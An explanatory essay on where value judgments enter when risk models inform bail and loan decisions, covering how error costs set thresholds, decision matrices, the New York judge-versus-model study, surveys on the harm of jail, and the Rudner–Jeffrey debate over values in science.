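# Where value judgments enter when machines predict and humans decide: bail and loans

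## How a risk score enters a bail or loan decision

Courts and lenders in the United States use statistical models to estimate how people will behave. In a bail case, the model estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. In a loan case, it estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or fail to repay. A judge or loan officer usually considers the estimate and makes the final decision, though some places use a fixed rule instead. Either way, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the model estimates only how likely an outcome is.

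Suppose a good model puts the risk at 20% for both a defendant and a loan applicant. Of 100 such defendants, about 20 would miss court if released. Jailing all 100 would detain about 80 people who would have turned up, while releasing them all would lead to about 20 missed hearings. The model cannot identify those 20 people in advance, and its 20% estimate does not determine whether 80 needless detentions are worse than 20 missed hearings.

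The loan decision works the same way. Suppose the bank lends $10,000 for a year at 10% interest to applicants with a 20% risk of default. If a default costs the bank the whole sum, it loses $1,200 per loan on average. If it can seize and sell a car, so that a default costs only $3,000, it gains $200 on average. A bank that wants profit should therefore refuse the loan in the first case and make it in the second, even though the risk is the same.

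### The two decisions

After an arrest, a judge or magistrate sets the conditions on which the person may leave jail before trial. The procedure varies widely across the country. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) describes the procedure in Kentucky, where a pretrial officer gathers information about the person and the incident and presents it to a judge within 24 hours of booking, usually by phone. The judge then decides in a few minutes. The mildest option is release on recognizance, which requires no bail payment. Under unsecured bail, the defendant also goes home but may owe a set sum after missing court or committing an offence. Under money bail, the defendant must post the sum before being released. Judges can also deny bail, which happens in about 1.8% of cases in Kentucky.

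Under money bail, the judge sets a sum, and whether the defendant stays in jail depends on whether anyone can pay it. This makes the decision harder to describe than "release or detain". McKay (2025) recounts one case in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial.

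In most of the country, the stated legal aim of bail is to set the least restrictive conditions that will ensure court appearance and public safety, where "public safety" usually means preventing offences before trial. A 20% risk of a new arrest bears directly on that aim. New York City is one exception. As Albright notes, the legal objective there covers only court appearance, so the risk of a new arrest does not bear directly on it.

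A bank has more freedom to choose its goal. It can approve an application, refuse it, or charge a riskier borrower a higher interest rate. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2024) uses as its running example a bank that seeks profit. The bank considers the probability of repayment, the interest rate, the loss on a default and what it could earn by putting the money elsewhere. A bank that adjusts its interest rate to the risk may refuse only the riskiest applicants.

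### From a recorded event to an action

A model learns to predict an event in somebody's records, called the outcome label. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool used in many US counties, has three: failure to appear, new criminal arrest and new violent criminal arrest. Their definitions are narrower in some ways, and wider in others, than the names suggest. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool's official guide, a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only when the court responds with a warrant or something similar, while a "new criminal arrest" includes even a citation or summons.

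The risk score is the model's estimate of how likely that event is, either as a probability or on a points scale. The PSA uses points. It draws on nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed hearings, and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new arrest. For violent arrest, it gives only a yes-or-no flag.

To turn a score on such a scale into a probability, a judge needs local records of what happened to people who received that score. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, examined 4,570 cases in which the defendant was released on a personal recognizance bond. About 14% of those with the lowest new-arrest score were rearrested before their case ended. The figure was 25% at a score of 2, 39% at 4 and 50% at 6, so no score on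 this scale matches the 20% in the example above.

Such a check bears on calibration. A score is calibrated if, among people given a risk of 20%, about 20% go on to have the predicted outcome. The risk that corresponds to a score can differ between a whole county and a group within it. Among Pennington County defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score, 1, 16% of white defendants missed court, against 57% of Native American defendants. This gap needs some caution because each group had fewer than 300 cases at that score. The county's system also never records both an arrest and a missed court date for the same case, so a defendant with a recorded arrest never counts as having missed court. Earlier validations elsewhere mostly found that the PSA predicted fairly well or better. Still, a Pennington County judge who thought that any defendant with a score of 1 would probably appear would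 have been wrong about most of the Native American defendants with that score.

A decision rule turns a risk score, and any other facts it uses, into an action such as release, detain, lend or refuse. The score at which the action changes is the threshold. If the rule only proposes an action and a human may depart from it, the proposal is a recommendation and the departure is an override. A threshold is hardly needed when there is a fixed number of places to hand out. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, gives the example of housing for homeless people in the US, where agencies rank applicants by need and work down the list until the housing runs out. Bail has no such limit, so judges choose how many people to burden with money bail as well as which ones, and a ranking by risk doesn't help them choose how many.

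Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a person classed as risky who would have caused no harm, and a false negative is a person classed as safe who goes on to cause harm. McKay points out that mistakes come to light only after lenient decisions, when a released defendant misses court or a borrower stops paying. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared or a refused applicant would have repaid. This gives the decision-maker a reason to be harsh that is unrelated to how bad the errors are.

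### Four arrangements

People tend to use "algorithm" for both the prediction and the recommendation. Albright separates the two by describing four arrangements, from least to most reliant on algorithms.

In the first arrangement, there is no algorithm. The judge or loan officer still predicts, since it is hard to set bail without some guess about what the defendant will do. The same person also sets the threshold while deciding the case, may never state either the guess or the threshold, and is free to use a different threshold next week.

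The second arrangement adds only a prediction. Kentucky worked this way before June 2011. Pretrial officers filled in a checklist of twelve questions worth up to 24 points. They could tell the judge over the phone whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and over), but judges did not hear the points. Judges formally still set the threshold in each case. But whoever chose the two cutoffs had created lines that a busy judge could easily adopt as thresholds, and a label like "high" encourages that, even though no action was attached to it.

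In the third arrangement, the human receives a prediction and a recommendation. Someone else sets the threshold for all such cases in advance, and the human can override the recommendation. Kentucky's legislature did this for bail in June 2011. Lenders do it when they recommend refusing applicants on the wrong side of a cutoff but let staff make the final decision. Albright calls a recommendation the product of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and stresses that the same predictions are consistent with many different recommendations.

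In the PSA, a separate document called a decision matrix maps scores to release conditions. APPR requires each court system to write its own matrix before it starts using the tool. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) describes the one used around Albuquerque, New Mexico, for people facing felony charges. All 4,176 cases in the sample with the lowest failure-to-appear score fell in cells where the recommendation was release without supervision. All 2,062 cases with the highest score fell in cells marked "Detain/Max Conditions", whatever the new-arrest score. In April 2023, after consulting prosecutors, public defenders and the state's court administration, the local courts replaced the wording about detention with the highest level of pretrial monitoring. By then, almost 18% of the cases in the sample had fallen in that category.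 The scoring method stayed the same, which shows that the word "detain" had come from the people who wrote the matrix and that they could remove it without changing the model. The episode is not evidence that rewording a matrix changes what happens to defendants, because Severson and Ferguson note that the supervision levels had not changed either.

In the fourth arrangement, a rule settles the case with no human decision. Kentucky's Administrative Release program, which became mandatory statewide in January 2017, worked this way. It released a defendant on recognizance without involving a judge if the arrest was an ordinary one (not, for instance, on a bench warrant), every charge was on a list of mostly minor misdemeanours, and the PSA-based risk score was below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. The state's Supreme Court set these conditions by order, before any of the arrests they applied to.

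The program's rule involved more than a cutoff on a score. By Albright's count, about 75% of cases had scores below 8, but only about 34% had eligible charges, so the list of charges limited automatic release more than the threshold did. The rule also could not send anyone to jail by itself, because defendants who failed any of its conditions went to a judge in the usual way.

McKay says the first and last arrangements get most of the scrutiny, though the middle two are common in high-stakes decisions. It is also hardest to tell who set the threshold actually applied in the middle two.

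### Modelers and decision-makers

Scantamburlo and colleagues come close to saying that the moral questions all arise after the prediction. They write that a prediction "per se, has no impact", and can influence a decision only through a policy or decision rule. They apply the point to COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that critics have accused of racial bias. In their view, discrimination occurs only when judges use its scores to make decisions.

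One proposal divides the work between a prediction-modeler and a decision-maker. The modeler, typically a data scientist and often in a different department or company, tries to predict well. The decision-maker, such as a bank manager, weighs the consequences and is responsible for the decision. The decision-maker has to specify what the model should predict. The modeler has to provide the model, information about its performance, and a way to convert its scores into probabilities if they aren't probabilities already. If the decision-maker also wants to treat groups fairly, they must name the groups, and the modeler must then supply calibration for each group and show how risk is distributed within it.

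The modeler should usually report the estimated risk, not just a yes or no. A model built for accuracy will predict "repays" for anyone more likely than not to repay. That includes the applicant with a 20% risk of default, so a bank that acts on the prediction will make the loan that loses $1,200 on average. The model has applied a 50% threshold that nobody at the bank chose. The right threshold depends on gains and losses that the modeler may know nothing about.

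The claim that predictions change decisions only through a decision rule is close to true by definition if a judge's unspoken habit counts as a rule. Scantamburlo and colleagues are willing to count a rule "operating, more or less consciously, in the decision-maker's mind". The more interesting claim, which could turn out to be false, is that whoever sets the decision rule makes most of the value judgments. Some philosophers hold that we can wrong people merely by what we believe about them, but Scantamburlo and colleagues set that debate aside, and it concerns a different wrong from jailing someone or refusing a loan.

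Value judgments can enter before anyone sets a threshold on a risk score, because the choice of what to predict already reflects what someone cares about. Suppose a county cares about violence but trains its model on arrests of any kind. No threshold will make the resulting score a measure of violence, however carefully the county weighs the model's errors.

Judges make the final decision, and they may not follow the threshold built into a recommendation. In Kentucky after June 2011, a judge could override the recommendation by giving the pretrial officer a reason as short as "flight risk". Zottola and colleagues advise Pennington County to find out how often its judges override, for whom and why. Without those figures, a county cannot tell whether its judges are applying the written threshold or their own.

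## How the costs of errors set the threshold

Once someone has decided how good or bad each possible result of a decision would be, the threshold can be calculated in the same way for bail and for loans. The calculation doesn't provide those value judgments, but it shows which ones are needed to set a threshold.

### From four payoffs to a threshold

The decision-maker chooses between a mild action (release the defendant, make the loan) and a harsh one (detain, refuse). The person either would or would not cause the harm if given the mild action. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) assigns a payoff to each of the four combinations.

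| | Person would cause no harm | Person would cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release or lend | benefit b00 | cost c01 |
| Detain or refuse | cost c10 | benefit b11 |

In each symbol, the first digit stands for the action (0 for mild, 1 for harsh) and the second for the person (0 for harmless, 1 for harmful). So c10 is the cost of a false positive, such as jailing someone who would have come to court, and c01 is the cost of a false negative, such as lending to someone who defaults. The benefits of correct decisions are b00 and b11.

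The decision-maker does not know which kind of person this is, only the risk, r. With a risk of 20%, r is 0.2, and the chance that the person is harmless, 1 − r, is 0.8. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives the average result of each action:

- release or lend: b00 × (1 − r) − c01 × r
- detain or refuse: b11 × r − c10 × (1 − r)

The harsh action is at least as good as the mild one when its average is at least as high. Collecting the terms for harmful people on the left and the terms for harmless people on the right gives

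(b11 + c01) × r ≥ (b00 + c10) × (1 − r)

and solving for r gives

r ≥ (b00 + c10) / (b00 + b11 + c01 + c10).

The fraction on the right is the threshold, t. Its numerator, b00 + c10, is the total loss from a false positive, which is the benefit the decision-maker gives up by not treating a harmless person mildly plus the cost of treating them harshly. Likewise, b11 + c01 is the total loss from a false negative. The threshold is therefore the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the two losses.

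Doubling all four payoffs doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 20% if a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Setting a threshold for bail therefore doesn't require putting a dollar value on liberty, but someone has to judge how bad a needless detention is compared with a crime or a missed hearing.

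### Thresholds for a loan

Suppose a bank gains $1,000 when a borrower repays, loses $6,000 when a borrower defaults, and neither gains nor loses when it refuses. Then b00 is $1,000, c01 is $6,000 and the other two payoffs are zero. The threshold is 1,000 / 7,000, or 14.3%, and the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is higher.

If the bank recovers more of its money, so that a default costs only $4,000, the threshold rises to 1,000 / 5,000, or 20%. Applicants with risks between 14.3% and 20% are now worth lending to, although nothing about them has changed. The same arithmetic explains the $10,000 loan in the previous section. The threshold was 9.1% when a default cost the whole sum and 25% when it cost $3,000, and the applicant's 20% risk lay between the two.

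The $1,000 profit the bank loses by refusing a good borrower is already included in b00, so entering it as c10 too would count it twice. With a $6,000 loss on default, this mistake would give a threshold of 2,000 / 8,000, or 25%. The bank would then lend to people with a 20% risk of default, losing an average of $400 on each.

The threshold also depends on what else the bank could do with the money. If it could earn a safe $200 elsewhere, a repaid loan is only $800 better than a refusal and a default is $6,200 worse, so the threshold falls from 14.3% to 11.4%.

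These gains and losses are all the bank's. An applicant who would have repaid also loses something when the bank refuses, perhaps a car they needed to get to work, but the bank counts that loss as zero. Valuing it at $500 and including it in the calculation would raise the threshold from 14.3% to 20%. Counting what a borrower loses by defaulting, such as fees, penalties and worse credit, would lower the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the best threshold for a bank may not be the best one for society. Somebody therefore has to decide whose gains and losses to count before calculating the threshold.

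### Bail, and whether every detention is a cost

For bail, Corbett-Davies and Goel replace the four payoffs with two quantities that are easier to think about: the cost of a detention and the benefit of preventing a crime. They set both payoffs from release at zero. Detaining a harmless person costs one detention. Detaining someone who would have offended prevents a crime but still costs one detention, so b11 is the benefit of preventing the crime minus the cost of the detention. When these go into the formula, the detention costs cancel in the bottom line, leaving

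t = cost of a detention / benefit of preventing a crime.

If preventing a crime does as much good as two detentions do harm, the risk threshold for detention is 50%. If it does as much good as five detentions do harm, the threshold is 20%. For example, jailing 100 defendants who each have a 20% risk prevents 20 crimes, and the good of preventing those crimes equals the harm of the 100 detentions.

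Another court might agree that a crime is five times as bad as a detention but see harm only in detaining people who would not have offended. It would count the 80 needless detentions as 80 units of harm, the detention of the 20 future offenders as none, and the 20 crimes as 100, so it should jail the whole group. Its threshold is 1 / (1 + 5), or 16.7%.

The court that counts every detention as a harm would release a defendant with an 18% risk, while the court that counts only needless detentions would jail him. A better estimate of his risk would not settle this disagreement, because the courts already agree about his risk and about how bad a crime is compared with a detention. They disagree about whether jailing someone who would have offended is a harm to that person that the court should count.

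When a crime is five times as bad as a detention, the two thresholds are 16.7% and 20%. The gap widens as detention becomes worse relative to crime. If a detention is exactly as bad as the crime it might prevent, a court that counts every detention as a harm has a threshold of 100%, while a court that counts only needless detentions has a threshold of 50%. If a detention is twice as bad as the crime, the first court can never justify it by the prevention of one crime, but the second can at a risk of 67%.

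### When one threshold is not enough

The derivation assumes that the estimated risk equals the true risk and that the payoffs are the same for everyone. It also assumes that the decision-maker is risk neutral, which means caring only about average results and not about how much results might vary.

That last assumption is hard to believe in bail. One defendant may lose a job over a week in jail while another loses very little, and a new arrest may be for shoplifting or for murder. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that costs might vary between individuals, and add that if detaining Black defendants did more social harm than detaining white ones, that might be a reason for group-specific thresholds. They also mention limited resources, as when a bank has more good applicants than money to lend, and decisions whose value depends on what happens to other people. They still consider a threshold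 rule "often a natural starting point", which seems fair. A court that thinks detaining some defendants does more harm than detaining others can put different payoffs into the same formula and apply a higher threshold to those defendants, but it then has to say openly who they are.

### Reading a threshold backwards

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad a false positive would have to be, relative to a false negative, for a given threshold t to be correct. That ratio is t divided by 1 − t. A threshold of 20% gives 0.2 / 0.8, so it is correct if a false positive is a quarter as bad as a false negative. A threshold of 5% is correct if a false positive is one-nineteenth as bad.

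Working backward from a threshold gives the relative weight of the two errors, but not the reasons for it. A 20% threshold would suit a court that counts every detention as a harm and considers preventing one crime worth five detentions, or a court that counts only needless detentions and considers preventing one crime worth four of them. We also can't infer that anyone believes in the ratio, since someone may have copied the threshold from another county or picked it because it filled the available jail beds.

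Even so, the exercise is a useful check on a proposed rule. Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants*, in the *Yale Law Journal*, gives the risks for people in the highest categories of three pretrial tools. The projected chance of any rearrest before trial was 10% for people in the top bracket of the federal tool. It was 16% over six months for people whom Florida's tool classed as high risk. The chance of a violent arrest within six months was about 8% for people whom the PSA flagged for violence.

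If a court detained everyone in one of these categories and counted every detention as a harm, it would be acting as if preventing one arrest justified about ten detentions with the federal tool and six with Florida's, and as if preventing one violent arrest justified about twelve with the PSA. These numbers are probably too low where the risk covers six months. A defendant who spends two months in jail can still be arrested in the other four, so each detention prevents fewer arrests than it would if it lasted all six months.

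Under the old legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person, the threshold would be very different. If the same ratio holds for predictions, a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative and the threshold is 91%. All three categories fall far below that. But Mayson points out that the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone was willing to restrain many more harmless people to prevent crime than to punish it, and that he gave no precise ratio.

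### A legal standard without a number

The law does not give courts a ratio for weighing the two kinds of error. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, explain that constitutional doctrine permits detention before trial when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty. The doctrine does not specify how to balance these interests, and the statutes are vague at best. Mayson found almost no public debate in the recent bail reform movement about how much risk was enough to justify detention. A generation earlier, many critics had argued that no probability of future crime could justify it, or that useful prediction was impossible.

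Risk tools make the gap in the law harder to ignore, because the designer of a tool with a "high risk" category has to pick a cut point. Mayson gives the example of New Jersey where, by her account, courts could detain a defendant on the tool's recommendation alone under the bail reform that took effect in January 2017. Whoever chose the cut point was in effect setting a legal threshold that the legislature had left unspecified.

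Mayson asks whether the risk threshold for detention should be any different for people who have not been accused of a crime. She does not try to derive the right threshold from payoffs. In her thought experiment, a state runs a risk tool on visitors to its motor vehicle office and briefly detains anyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object strongly, yet Florida's tool put defendants with the same risk in its high-risk category. Mayson argues that there is no clear constitutional, moral or practical basis for treating a defendant differently from a visitor who poses the same risk when the aim is only to prevent future crime in general.

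Her argument rules out some combinations of views without fixing a threshold. Someone who would release the driver at 16% has to release the defendant too, or explain what difference the pending charge makes. One possible explanation is that the charge makes the defendant partly responsible for the risk. That would change how much the defendant's time in jail should count, but not the probability.

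### Asking people what jail is worth

Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure the missing costs with a survey method they call relative harm valuation. They asked people to imagine being jailed and being the victim of a crime, and to compare the two. For example, they asked how much time in jail would be as bad as being burgled, and whether people would choose a month in jail or a burglary.

The usual way to price something that nobody sells is to ask what people would pay to get it or avoid it, but their answers depend partly on how much money they have. In an article for Inquest, an online publication about criminal justice, a group that includes Stevenson and Mayson argues that comparing one harm with another avoids this problem. The method also makes it harder to dismiss a hypothetical detainee's suffering, because respondents have to imagine being that person.

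The median respondent judged one day in jail to be as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class. People who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave quite similar answers, which is some evidence that the others had not misjudged what jail is like.

These answers lead to very high thresholds. If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, a court that counts the harm of every detention should jail someone for a month only if it expects that person to commit at least one assault during the month if released. Jailing five people who each have a 20% chance of committing an assault would prevent one assault on average but do as much harm as five. Preventing a robbery would not justify a month in jail, even if the court were certain the robbery would otherwise happen.

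Existing tools do not identify people who are that dangerous. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty such people for a month to prevent one violent arrest. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention to prevent crime is almost never warranted if the law values the welfare of defendants and victims by the same standard.

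Counting only needless detentions would cut the threshold for a month in jail from 100% to 50%, still twenty times the 2.5% risk. Many offences never lead to an arrest, but even if only one violent offence in four did, the true risk would be about 10%, still below both thresholds. To justify detaining the whole COMPAS group at the measured risk, a court would have to give a defendant's month in jail about a fortieth of the weight the median respondent gave it. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that something like this discount does operate in practice, though no one states it.

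Some people would openly defend giving a defendant's welfare less weight. A defendant facing a credible charge of threatening someone does not seem to have quite the same claim as the person they threatened. Stevenson and Mayson reply that the presumption of innocence and the ban on punishment before trial rule out such a discount. But they admit that the intuition is strong, that ignoring it seems unjust in some cases, and that their article does not resolve the conflict. The survey cannot resolve it either, because respondents said how bad jail would be for them, not how much a defendant's suffering should count.

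A related objection is that choosing between two harms to oneself is different from imposing a harm on one person to spare someone else a different one. I might prefer an assault to a month in jail, but it does not follow that the state may expose my neighbour to an assault to keep a stranger out of jail. People who think the state should never jail anyone for a crime they have not yet committed will also find the survey irrelevant. Stevenson and Mayson accept that many thoughtful people hold this view. They have the narrower aim of working out what follows from applying the balancing test in current law literally.

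The comparison also leaves out some costs, including neighbours' fear of crime, the harm jail does to families, and the money spent on prosecution and jails. Stevenson and Mayson expect these costs to fall on both sides and leave the main result unchanged, which is plausible, but they did not measure this. The median also hides disagreement, since half the respondents would accept less jail than the median to avoid the same crime. A legislature would still have to decide whether the median person's trade-off should bind everyone.

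Other surveys have found a similar aversion to being locked up. Bambauer and Roth (2021) used comparable questions to study whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm that crimes cause. Their initial results suggested that sentences for some crimes routinely are, and they offered the survey as a proof of concept. That status seems right, since courts that adopted the numbers as they stand would release most of the people now held for dangerousness. Still, the figures are so far from the ratios implied by the tools' high-risk categories that an error of a factor of two or three in the survey would not close the gap.

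Stevenson and Mayson set aside the risk that a defendant will miss court, so their survey gives no cost ratio for New York, where judges may legally consider only that risk.

### What better predictions could do in New York City

The best-known attempt to measure what a risk model could add to bail decisions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). It studied arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. In 758,027 cases, a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. The researchers set aside about 203,000 of these for a final check and worked with the other 554,689.

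The researchers trained a set of gradient-boosted decision trees to predict failure to appear from the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. Each tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no splits, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For convenience, the researchers use the word "crime" for a failure to appear in the New York data, so their headline crime figures are for missed court dates. They also treat the judge's choice as either release or jail, although judges often set money bail.

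The judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions for the riskiest defendants. Among the riskiest 1%, the model predicted that 62.6% would miss court if released. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

This alone does not prove that the judges misjudged the risk. A judge who thinks detention is terrible might knowingly release someone with a 60% risk. Judges can release risky people because they set a high threshold for detention, which is a value judgment, or because they predict badly, which is a mistake. To tell these apart, the researchers needed to know how judges ranked defendants by risk, and judges do not write that down.

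The researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, the judge who hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. The types of defendant did not appear to differ systematically between judges, so the researchers treated the assignment as effectively random. They then sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower.

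If the second group of judges differed from the most lenient judges only in having a lower threshold, its extra detentions should have come from the riskiest people whom the lenient judges released. All of these detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. This is good evidence that judges ranked defendants differently from the model.

The outcomes suggest that the model's ranking predicted missed court dates better than the judges' did. The second group of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Starting from the lenient judges' decisions and jailing additional people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 2.8 points. Whether the judges were mistaken also depends on what they were trying to prevent, because a judge who wants to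 prevent violence might rationally jail someone who is likely to appear in court. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later re-examined the New York data with that difficulty in mind.

### Guessing what jailed defendants would have done

Any such comparison has a selective labels problem, because the records include outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released. If judges jail people for good reasons that never enter the data, outcomes among the released will understate the risk that the jailed defendants would have posed.

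Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with gang tattoos. Suppose judges always jail young defendants who have tattoos that signal high risk, and the data include age but not tattoos. A model trained on released defendants would learn about young people only from those without such tattoos, so it would underestimate the risk of releasing all young defendants.

The comparison between lenient and strict judges mostly avoids this problem. It starts with people the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are recorded, and works out what would have happened if a judge had jailed some of them, since a jailed defendant cannot skip court. The comparison does assume that lenient judges are not unusually good at spotting risks that the data leave out. To check this, the researchers trained a model on the defendants the lenient judges released and used it to predict outcomes for people released by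 stricter judges. The predictions matched the actual outcomes well, which is evidence against the lenient judges having such an advantage.

Replacing the judges' choices altogether is harder to evaluate, because a new rule would also release some people whom the judges jailed, and no record shows whether they would have missed court. The researchers gave each of them the outcome of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They then tested a worst case, in which the most lenient judges never jailed anyone needlessly, so every defendant of the kind those judges detained would have missed court if released. Under that assumption, about 58% of the reduction in missed court dates remained, as did about 44% of the reduction in jailing.

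That test is demanding, so the result is hard to dismiss as a product of missing data. But the result is not a forecast, because the simulations assume that judges would follow the model's ranking in every case. The researchers say that only a trial could show the effect of giving the ranking to real judges.

### One set of scores, many possible rules

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) report that the same scores could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The table below uses release rates from the paper's 2017 version to show roughly what this means for 1,000 defendants.

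| | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Model's ranking, same amount of jailing | 264 | 85 |
| Model's ranking, same number of missed court dates | 154 | 113 |

Compared with the judges' decisions, the model's ranking can produce either fewer missed court dates for the same amount of jailing, or less jailing for the same number of missed court dates. If these are the only two things that matter, anyone who dislikes both should welcome either change, however they weigh one against the other. The researchers chose these two comparisons because they did not know how judges or society weighed jail against missed hearings.

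A court that adopted the ranking would still have to choose between keeping 264 people in jail and keeping 154. The higher number means 110 more detentions and about 28 fewer missed court dates, or roughly four detentions for each missed date avoided. A court that thinks one missed date is as bad as five detentions should keep all 264 in jail, while a court that thinks it is only as bad as three should release the extra 110. Both courts could use the same model without making a statistical mistake.

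The court has more than these two options. Moving the threshold a little at a time produces a range of rules, from releasing everyone to releasing no one, each with its own number of detentions and missed court dates. Better predictions allow fewer missed dates for any given number of detentions, but the court still has to choose a rule.

Kleinberg and colleagues tried to infer the thresholds that judges were already using. For each of the four stricter groups of judges, they looked at defendants whom that group jailed but more lenient judges released. They estimated thresholds of at least about 40%, 35%, 34% and 31%, from the most lenient of the four groups to the strictest. If every detention counts as a harm, these thresholds value a missed court date at no more than about 2.5 to 3.3 detentions. Judges who held those values and trusted the model should prefer the option with less jailing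 in the table. But the percentages are the model's estimates of risk, not the judges' own. A judge who thought a defendant's risk was 60% when the model's estimate was 31% may have been applying a much higher threshold. The researchers also call their method of choosing the figures somewhat arbitrary.

They also simulated a warning that would make judges jail any defendant they were about to release whose score was above one of these thresholds. With the threshold at about 40%, the jailing rate would rise by 2.9 percentage points and missed court dates would fall by 11.8%. At about 31%, the jailing rate would rise by 6.7 percentage points and missed court dates would fall by 23.4%. Both simulations use the same scores, and the researchers describe the choice of threshold as "a normative matter".

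The gains from better ranking were smaller elsewhere but followed the same pattern. In national data on 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, the model predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Using its ranking to decide whom to release could reduce these outcomes by 18.8% at the same release rate, or reduce jailing by 24.5% at the same rate of missed court dates or new arrests.

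If a model could tell exactly who would miss court, every risk would be either 0 or 100%, and any threshold in between would lead to the same decisions. The cost ratio matters so much because real models are far less accurate. Most defendants have risks somewhere in the middle, and for them the decision depends on how bad someone thinks an unnecessary month in jail is compared with a missed court date.

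## Value judgments made before any threshold is set

The threshold formula takes an estimated risk as its input. If estimating that risk involved no value judgments, a court or bank could leave the model to statisticians and argue only about the threshold. Philosophers of science disagreed about a similar question in the 1950s, and their arguments also apply to risk scores.

### Can a scientist just report a probability?

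Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that moral judgments are part of scientific work itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

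Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is free of active virus might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the batch, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less dangerous use. The scientist can avoid the conflict by giving both the doctor and the vet the probability and letting each decide.

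Rudner had already considered the idea that scientists could avoid value judgments by reporting only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist still has to judge whether the evidence for it is good enough.

Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that the view he had been driven to faced "great difficulties". It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it didn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of physics without attaching probabilities to them. He considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to his view. He was more confident that nobody can accept a hypothesis once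 and for all in a way that suits every use of it. Sterkenburg notes in *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025) that philosophers usually cite Jeffrey as if he had simply recommended reporting probabilities.

### The same dispute about algorithms

Having a modeler predict and someone else decide is close to what Jeffrey proposed. Two courts that disagree about how many detentions are justified to prevent one missed hearing can use the same 20% estimate, just as the doctor and the vet can use the same probability.

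Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies Rudner's argument to machine learning. She imagines a program that tells human shapes from other shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be acceptable for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy. Nobody can say whether the program is accurate enough without knowing what people will use it for.

Johnson also considers the defence, along Jeffrey's lines, that COMPAS only supplies a confidence rating. According to Sterkenburg, her response emphasizes how people use such programs to make decisions. That is a fair point against a company that sells a score to courts and disclaims any interest in what judges do with it, but it doesn't show that the estimate contains a value judgment. If 20% of similar defendants miss court, 20% is the right estimate even if a judge uses it badly.

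Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in ways similar to human decisions, because designing them involves trade-offs. In Sterkenburg's summary, these trade-offs arise at stages that include framing the problem, choosing the data, balancing accuracy against ease of explanation, and deciding what form the output will take.

Rudner thought it was weak to argue that scientists make value judgments when they choose what to study, because an opponent can reply that this choice comes before the science starts. That reply may defend the view that science itself is free of value judgments, but it is of little use to a judge, who receives the answer to a question that someone else chose.

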